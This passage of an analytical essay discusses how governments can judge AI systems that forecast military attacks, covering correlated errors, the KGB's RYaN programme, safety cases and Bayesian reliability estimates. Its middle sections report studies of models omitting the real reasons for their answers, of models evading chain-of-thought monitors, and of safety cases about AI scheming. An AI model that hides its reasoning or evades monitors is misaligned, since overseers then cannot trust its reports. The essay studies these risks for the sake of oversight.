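The evidence on forecasting is less clear. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, and concluded that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If half of the events happened, two forecasters who independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75,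 so 0.77 is weak evidence of shared mistakes. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. These are old models, and they answered without searching the news.

A small amount of shared error can remove most of the value of agreement. Three systems might each have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If their errors were independent, three warnings together would have a likelihood ratio of 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, and would raise a 1% probability of attack to 84%. But if half of each system's false alarms had a common cause, such as a false news story that all three read, all three would give a false alarm together in about 5% of quiet periods. Their joint warning would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 10 and would raise the probability to 9%, compared with 7.5% for a single system's warning.

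An all-clear on which the systems agree has the same weakness. If the three systems make errors independently, the chance that they all miss an attack is 0.8%. If 15% of attackers hide their preparations from every source the systems read, that chance is 15%. A government would therefore gain more by giving its systems different evidence, such as satellite images for one and financial data for another, than by adding a fourth system that reads the same news.

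### The KGB's search for signs of attack

Reports can also agree because whoever asked for them wanted a particular answer. In the early 1980s the highest priority of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was RYaN, a worldwide search for signs of an American surprise attack. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The main American source on the programme is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that became public in 2015.

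RYaN included a computer model that the KGB had started using in 1979. The model used 40,000 weighted pieces of data to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60% and thought that a fall below 40% would be critical. By 1984 the figure was 45%. The model's builders reportedly chose factors they thought had been decisive in the Second World War, and there had never been a nuclear attack on which to test the thresholds. The board suspected that a numerical model appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers, but it could not establish how much the model influenced them.

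KGB officers abroad supplied the other part of the evidence. In February 1983 Moscow told its offices in NATO countries to report on preparations for an attack every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. Officers also had to watch for movements of gold, expensive jewellery and rare paintings. In London, none of the political officers who worked on RYaN believed an attack was imminent, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. Yet the office kept sending alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demand for them.

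The alarming reports from many capitals weren't independent, because the officers were all following the same order, though they could look like independent confirmation to Moscow. Even independent reports could have been weak evidence. Suppose an officer had a 90% chance of sending an alarming report if the United States was preparing an attack and an 85% chance if it wasn't. Each report would have a likelihood ratio of 1.06, and twenty independent reports would multiply the odds of an attack by only about 3.

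In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which it practised releasing nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, points out that new features of that year's exercise matched items on the KGB's list of warning signs. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Historians disagree sharply about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The Archive considers a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board strong evidence that the scare was real. The board relied partly on Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who had defected to Britain.

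If someone asks a language model for signs of an attack, it will probably find some. Users can test for this by asking another copy of the model for signs that no attack is coming, then asking both for a probability. If the two answers differ a lot, the wording of the request explains part of the alarm.

### Facts that people can check

People need less trust in a warning's source if the warning leads them to facts they can check. In September 1962 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. On October 14 an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites there, and the next day analysts identified medium-range missiles in the photographs.

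President Kennedy's advisers still had to rely on experts to read the pictures. His brother Robert later wrote that one site looked to him like a field cleared for a farm or the basement of a house. The analysts had compared the shapes with photographs of missiles in Moscow parades and with manuals from a Soviet officer who was spying for the West. But other analysts could repeat the comparison, and planes could photograph the sites again. A president who doubted the September estimate had no similar way to check it.

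Photographs can also mislead. In April 1961 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, showed the UN a photograph of a bomber that a Cuban defector had supposedly flown. The CIA had painted the Cuban markings on the plane, apparently without Stevenson's knowledge. On October 25, 1962, he showed the Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. These deserved more belief because the United States could keep taking new ones and Cuba could have refuted them by letting inspectors in.

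Kennedy's advisers could not tell from the photographs why the missiles were there. They considered several motives, including protecting Cuba, gaining leverage over Berlin and catching up with the larger American missile force. The photographs also did not show that the Soviet forces had brought nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which Americans learned only decades later.

The difference between facts and intentions mattered even more before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Commercial satellites had photographed Russian camps and armour near the border for months, and American officials released estimates of how large the force would become. Other governments could confirm most of this but disagreed about the purpose of the buildup. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that March that French intelligence had thought conquering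 Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options.

The American evidence about Vladimir Putin's intentions was harder to share without exposing its sources. On February 3 a State Department spokesman said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invading. When a reporter asked to see the evidence, the spokesman replied that he had just delivered it. People who remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had some reason to be sceptical, though the warning of an invasion was right.

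Suppose the probability of war is 5%, and a system warns that an army is moving blood supplies to the border. If such a movement is ten times as likely before an attack as at other times, it would raise the probability to 34%. A government that sees a 50% chance that the report is false would put the probability at about 20%. Sending a satellite or an agent to look could raise that to 34% if the movement is confirmed, or return it to 5% if it is not, without anyone having to decide how reliable the system is. But confirming the movement can't raise the probability above 34% without more evidence of what the army intends. The factor of ten is also a judgement, based on the few earlier cases.

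An all-clear gives people less to check than a warning does, because it usually rests on a lack of evidence. A government can find out whether the system had recent, cloud-free images of the important bases, but it can't check for preparations it doesn't know to look for.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

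According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo list to a chatbot, which combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent the report out. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the boarding.

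The account rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* cites four sources for the move to intercept the ship and two for the claim that aircraft were already in the air. Only one source said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

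If the account is right, the failure was easier to prevent than a mistake about an enemy's intentions, because a ship's cargo is a matter of fact and the military already had the intelligence that exposed the error. People acted before the error was found because the report looked like those they were used to trusting, although its format was no evidence that anyone had checked the cargo. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, officials told CNN that no common standard exists for verifying AI-generated information. It would help to require that every claim in a report link to the original document, and that someone other than the author read that document before anybody acts.

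### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Language models usually explain their forecasts, but an explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so the detail in an explanation isn't a sign that it reports what influenced the answer.

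Another Anthropic study from 2025, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

The reasons AI forecasters give can also leave out what influenced their forecasts. In the backtests of *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, reasoning models almost never mentioned later events, even though knowing about them had evidently helped.

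A model's stated reasoning is more informative when the task is too hard to do without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued this in "When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors" (2025), which found that models that had to work through a difficult problem in writing needed a lot of help to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning. This may apply to a forecast that requires combining dozens of reports, but it may not apply to a quick estimate of 2%, since a model could produce the number first and the reasons afterwards.

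Whether an explanation is faithful to the system's reasoning matters less when it cites facts that people can check. If a system warns of an attack and points to missiles in a photograph, the missiles are evidence even if the system would have given the warning without them. Faithfulness matters for the probability, because a forecast of 30% may depend on something the explanation omits, such as a planted article. It also matters for what the system leaves out. Suppose a system reads 100,000 documents about a country that has no plans to attack, and one in a thousand contains something alarming by chance. The system can then list a hundred alarming facts, all of them true. Users can guard against this by choosing the warning signs beforehand and asking the system to report which ones are absent.

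Running a forecast again without some of its sources can help expose planted reports, and it also tests the system's explanation. If the explanation for a 30% forecast is mainly the movement of blood supplies, but the forecast stays at 30% without any reports of that movement, the movement was probably not the main reason. If the forecast falls to 8%, it probably was, and the government knows which fact to check before it acts.

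## Building a case for relying on a warning system

A government deciding whether to rely on a warning system may have a few real cases, thousands of ordinary forecasts, some backtests and staged attacks, and a set of consistency checks. None of these is enough by itself. Engineers who certify reactors and aircraft face much the same problem, and they combine their evidence in a safety case, also called an assurance case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

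A safety case starts from a claim about one use. For a warning system, the claim might be that the government can cancel its extra surveillance flights over a country whenever the system gives an all-clear. Its writers then break this into smaller claims: the system catches most attacks, its sources would show the preparations, the adversary can't control those sources, and the current model works as well as the one that was tested. They list the evidence under each. A long record of good election forecasts supports only part of the first of these smaller claims and none of the others.

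The writers should also look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter safety cases, makes this search a central step because people building a case tend to notice evidence that confirms it.

Small doubts about each part of an argument can add up to a large doubt about the whole. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The fragment has seven parts. If they are independent and the argument needs all of them, 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each part, and 90% confidence in each part gives 48% confidence in the whole. Two separate arguments for the same claim can justify more confidence than one. If each has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that both fail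 is 4%, provided they don't share a mistake.

### How design evidence reduces the testing needed

The earlier test of 29 attacks caught in a row left out everything the government knew beforehand. Bayesian methods can include that knowledge, but they normally require a probability for every possible miss rate. Hardly anyone can state these probabilities with confidence, and they largely determine the answer when there are few failures to learn from.

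In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only one or two judgements, such as "I am 90% sure that the system misses at most 1% of attacks". The assessor then considers every set of prior probabilities that fits these judgements and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Say the government wants to be 95% sure that the miss rate is below 10%. The least favourable prior puts the 90% on a miss rate of exactly 1%, and the other 10% on a miss rate just above the limit, where a bad system is hardest to recognise. Each attack the system catches then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, in favour of the good system. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, so the number of catches n must satisfy

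9 × 1.1ⁿ ≥ 19

Eight catches are enough. The result depends heavily on the starting judgement:

| Confidence beforehand that the system misses at most 1% | Attacks it must catch in a row |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 8 |
| 50% | 31 |
| 10% | 54 |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles without a death fell to 69 million for an assessor already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rose to 476 million for one only 10% sure.

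A single miss after eight catches would cut the government's confidence from 95% to no more than 66%, and the system would need at least 24 more catches to restore it. The method also can't support a claim stronger than the starting judgement, so however many attacks the system caught, the government could not conclude that it misses fewer than 1% of them.

The 90% figure is the weak point. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of faults. Nobody has that history for AI systems that forecast war, and most established ways of verifying a design don't work for machine learning. A government that guessed 90% would be substituting its guess for evidence from 21 of the 29 attacks.

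British regulators avoided the problem in another way when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that the reactor's shutdown software was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Later testing supported the one-in-1,000 figure.

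A warning system could have a simple backup too, such as a rule that analysts investigate whenever an army moves its field hospitals. If the AI catches 70% of attacks and the rule catches 60% of those the AI misses, together they catch 88% of all attacks. The rule would add false alarms, but people could check it far more easily than they could check a language model.

Bishop and colleagues also show how to include the remaining doubt in a decision. If there is a probability x that the miss rate is worse than y, the chance of missing the next attack could be as high as

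x + y − xy

An assessor who is 90% sure that the system misses at most 10% of attacks must allow for a 19% chance of a miss. This worst case includes a 10% chance that the system never catches anything, which a single caught attack rules out. Under the same worst-case reasoning, the chance of a miss falls to 12.4% after one catch and 10.6% after five. This is a strong argument for using short records, because the first few real cases lower the chance of a miss far more than later ones do.

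The calculation treats attacks as independent tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025) warn in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that small departures from independence can change such results a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that more successes can even reduce justified confidence when the other evidence is weak. An unreliable system can also produce an unbroken run if its successes come in long streaks, so the run may be weak evidence of how the system will perform after the streak ends. A warning system that had caught the same adversary's preparations five times would raise this concern.

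Evidence from older models or smaller conflicts can still count, but only to a limited extent. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car that completes 200 test scenarios without failure after moving to a new setting. The conservative confidence in its safety is 84.4% without evidence from the old setting and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from it. Further scenarios from the old setting add almost nothing. The limit depends on the assessor's starting judgements, including how sure they are that the car does no worse in the new setting.

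### How nuclear accident estimates turned out

Reactor licensing has long relied on estimated rates of accidents that are too rare to observe at any one plant. Engineers list the events that could start an accident and trace how each would develop if particular safeguards failed. They then combine the failure rates of equipment and operators along each path. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) gives typical estimates of one core-damage accident in every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, and a large release of radioactivity about a tenth as often.

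The world's reactors had by then run for a total of 10,000 to 15,000 years. Even the highest of these estimates implied only about one core-damage accident and 0.1 large releases over that time. Sornette and colleagues count three to five core-damage accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima, where three reactors melted down) and two to four large releases.

Three core-damage accidents are only mild evidence against the estimates, because there was an 8–19% chance of at least that many if the estimates were right. Two large releases are much stronger evidence, because the chance of that was 1% or less. But the estimates were for light-water reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a different design. Excluding it leaves one large release, which had a 10–14% chance of happening. Sornette and colleagues accept that the numbers are too small for broad conclusions.

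They therefore turned to a database of 99 nuclear accidents and incidents from 1952 to 2009, most of them much smaller. Events ten times as costly were only about a fifth as frequent. Events costing more than a billion dollars were about a hundred times as frequent as risk curves from the 1970s had predicted, though this comparison is rough because the database mixes different kinds of nuclear facility and the curves are old. The rate of incidents fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl, but the proportion that became very costly didn't noticeably change.

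The models generally treated each reactor separately, assumed a good safety culture, and included only unintentional human errors. They also gave too little weight to failures that set off further failures, and to disasters such as the Fukushima tsunami that hit several reactors at once. Sornette and colleagues still think the method has been very useful for finding and fixing weak safeguards, which doesn't require the total to be right.

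A developer who calculates a warning system's miss rate from the system's parts can see which part to improve. But the calculated rate is probably too low, because the attacker will be looking for whatever the calculation omits.

### Safety cases for AI

AI developers have started to publish safety cases, and outside reviews have found serious gaps in them. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company said a model would need some awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most capable humans to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

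Six reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's safety case. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company had not defined "severe harm", and the reviewers could not tell whether it had used the case in deciding to release the model. They also found little support for the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million without anyone having to hide anything, after a faulty software deployment sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. The reviewers praised the case for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly, which also made the weak premise easier to find.

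A conclusion can be right even if the case for it is poor. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the small size and the wording of a staff survey, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed partly because of its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

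Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A similar fault would be especially dangerous in a warning system, because a broken data feed and a peaceful neighbour can both produce an all-clear. A safety case for relying on all-clears should therefore explain how operators would discover a fault, for example by regularly feeding test signals into a copy of the system.

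Feakins and colleagues make the broader criticism that AI safety cases are mostly written after development. Aircraft engineers base their confidence in an aircraft on the decisions they made throughout its design, as well as on tests. When developers write the case at the end, it can become "paper safety", a document written to approve whatever they have built. A government that buys a forecaster based on another company's language model will find this hard to avoid, because it had no say in the design.

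An organization deciding whether to rely on a warning system could at least ask for more access to it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will let outside evaluators see source code, training data and versions of its models saved during training. But even with good access, test results may not be very informative beyond the settings tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that they are.

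### When a warning justifies a response

How strong the case needs to be depends on what the government plans to do. A response has a cost, C, whether or not an attack is coming. If the attack would cause a loss L and the response would prevent a share s of it, then at a probability of attack p the response saves psL on average. It is worth taking when

p > C / (sL)

The simpler threshold in the first section, C/L, assumed that the precaution would prevent the whole loss. For a loss of 1,000, half of which each response would prevent, the thresholds are:

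| Response | Cost | Probability of attack needed | Likelihood ratio needed at a 1% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A check, such as extra surveillance flights | 1 | 0.2% | None |
| Mobilisation | 50 | 10% | 11 |
| A pre-emptive strike | 400 | 80% | 396 |

A system that catches 90% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 9% gives warnings with a likelihood ratio of 10. At a base rate of 1%, a warning raises the probability of attack to about 9%. That is high enough to justify the check, but slightly too low for mobilisation and far too low for a strike.

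The check can provide the evidence that the warning alone lacks. Suppose the flights would find preparations in 80% of cases where an attack is coming and 8% of cases where it isn't, and their errors are independent of the system's. If they find preparations, the probability of an attack rises from 9% to 50%, which justifies mobilising but still not striking. If they find nothing, it falls to about 2%. A government can therefore use a warning it only partly trusts, as long as it has an inexpensive way to check it first.

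A check prevents losses only through the actions that follow it. If the actions that followed the flights would prevent a tenth of the loss instead of half, the flights' threshold would be 1%.

For a warning alone to justify the strike, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.23%, even with a 90% hit rate. About 1,300 country-years with neither an attack nor a false alarm could establish that, and a system covering 100 countries would collect them in 13 years. But nearly all of them would be calm years, and leaders consider a strike in a crisis, when false alarms are more likely. Estimates of both the base rate and the false-alarm rate would then have to come from past crises, which are much scarcer.

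### Why an all-clear needs more evidence

At a base rate of 1%, the check is worth making even without a warning. Only an all-clear could justify skipping it, and the value of an all-clear depends on how many attacks the system misses. The next table keeps the false-alarm rate at 9% and changes the hit rate:

| Hit rate | Probability of attack after a warning | Probability of attack after an all-clear |
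| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9.2% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.55% |

The lower hit rate reduces the probability of an event after a warning by less than half, but makes it five times as high after an all-clear. A government that overestimated the hit rate this badly would still be right to check after a warning, but it would be wrong to stop checking after an all-clear.

The evidence is also weakest on how often the system misses attacks, which is what people most need to know before relying on an all-clear. Quiet years show how often it gives false alarms, but they contain no attacks for it to miss. People also have less to check when the system gives an all-clear than when it gives a warning.

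In this example, the government can skip the flights after an all-clear if the hit rate is above about 82%. Showing this with 95% confidence from the record alone would require the system to catch 16 attacks in a row. With conservative Bayesian inference, a much shorter record can be enough. An assessor who is 90% sure that the system misses at most 10% of attacks must allow for a 19% chance of a miss. That leaves a 0.21% risk of attack after an all-clear, which is slightly too high to skip the flights. Once the system has caught one attack, the risk falls to 0.14% and the government can skip them. This conclusion depends on the assessor's 90% confidence being justified, and it assumes that the next attacker will be no harder to detect than the last.

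Governments might hope to extend their trust gradually, as aviation authorities do. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that the safety evidence needed to certify a new aircraft has to cover only the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are flying, rather than its whole life. Experience from those months then becomes evidence for the next period, when the fleet is larger.

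The method suits alarms but is much less useful for all-clears. Unlike a safe flight, which tests an aircraft's software, a year without an attack doesn't test whether a warning system would notice one. A government could cut its surveillance flights a little each year, see no attack, and eventually stop them altogether, having learned almost nothing about how often the system misses attacks.

### Fatigue, deference and decisions that can't wait

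Many inexpensive responses can add up to a large total cost, but they are still worthwhile if each prevents more expected loss than it costs. A hundred checks after warnings like the one above would cost 100 and prevent an expected loss of about 4,600. However, responses may compete for the same aircraft, analysts or ministers' time. If the government can make only twenty checks, it should save them for the warnings with the highest probabilities, and the threshold rises above 0.2%.

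Some responses also make war more likely. If mobilising alarms the other side and raises the risk of attack by two percentage points, it adds 10 to the expected loss (2% of the 500 that would still be lost in an attack). The probability of attack needed to justify mobilising then rises from 10% to 12%.

False alarms also do harm if they make people stop responding to warnings. In the example, about ten out of eleven warnings would be false alarms. In "False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties" (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that a tornado could be expected to kill 12–29% more people in parts of the United States where the proportion of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

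JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for "Cry Wolf Effect?" (2019). A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether respondents said they took shelter, and respondents had little idea what the rate was. Casualties are a better measure than people's own accounts of what they did, but places with more false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect casualties.

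Officials are probably more like doctors than like tornado survivors, because they see every alarm and have to respond to it. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug-safety alerts. Many of the overrides were reasonable, but an alert that people nearly always dismiss isn't much protection. If alarm fatigue halved the share of the loss that mobilisation prevents, from 50% to 25%, the probability at which mobilising is worthwhile would double to 20%. Giving leaders a probability instead of an alarm may help, because a 9% forecast followed by peace doesn't look like a mistake.

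People can also trust a system too much. In "Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?" (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of certain events, while students whose aid failed to point out those events responded to only 59%, although their instruments showed the events just as clearly.

An all-clear from a warning system could make a government less safe if it leads analysts to relax. In a hypothetical case, analysts working alone would catch 85% of attacks. If they relax after getting a system that catches 80%, and notice only a fifth of the attacks it misses, the analysts and the system together would catch 84%.

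Expertise makes people less likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. In "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 46% when it was wrong.

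In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) cites evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand difficult judgements to a model, and worries that leaders will be afraid to take back control once events move at machine speed. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said at a conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that she wanted prediction to inform her up to the point of decision, with human judgement and responsibility from there. But the radiologists were also responsible for their decisions, and many still followed bad advice. A better safeguard is for analysts to write down their own estimates before they see the system's. Forethought also recommends publishing where forecasting tools do well and badly, so that users know when to be more sceptical.

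Some decisions leave no time for a small first step. A leader who has a few minutes to respond to a reported missile attack can't send a plane to look. American officers could check the false alarm of November 1979 within minutes only because they already had separate satellites and radars. Governments can prepare for such decisions by building separate sensors and by protecting their forces well enough that leaders can wait out a first strike before responding.

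Permanently giving up a precaution is just as hard to do in stages. A government that disbands its reserves because its warning system has reported no threat for years may need a decade to rebuild them, so a warning a few months before an attack would come too late.
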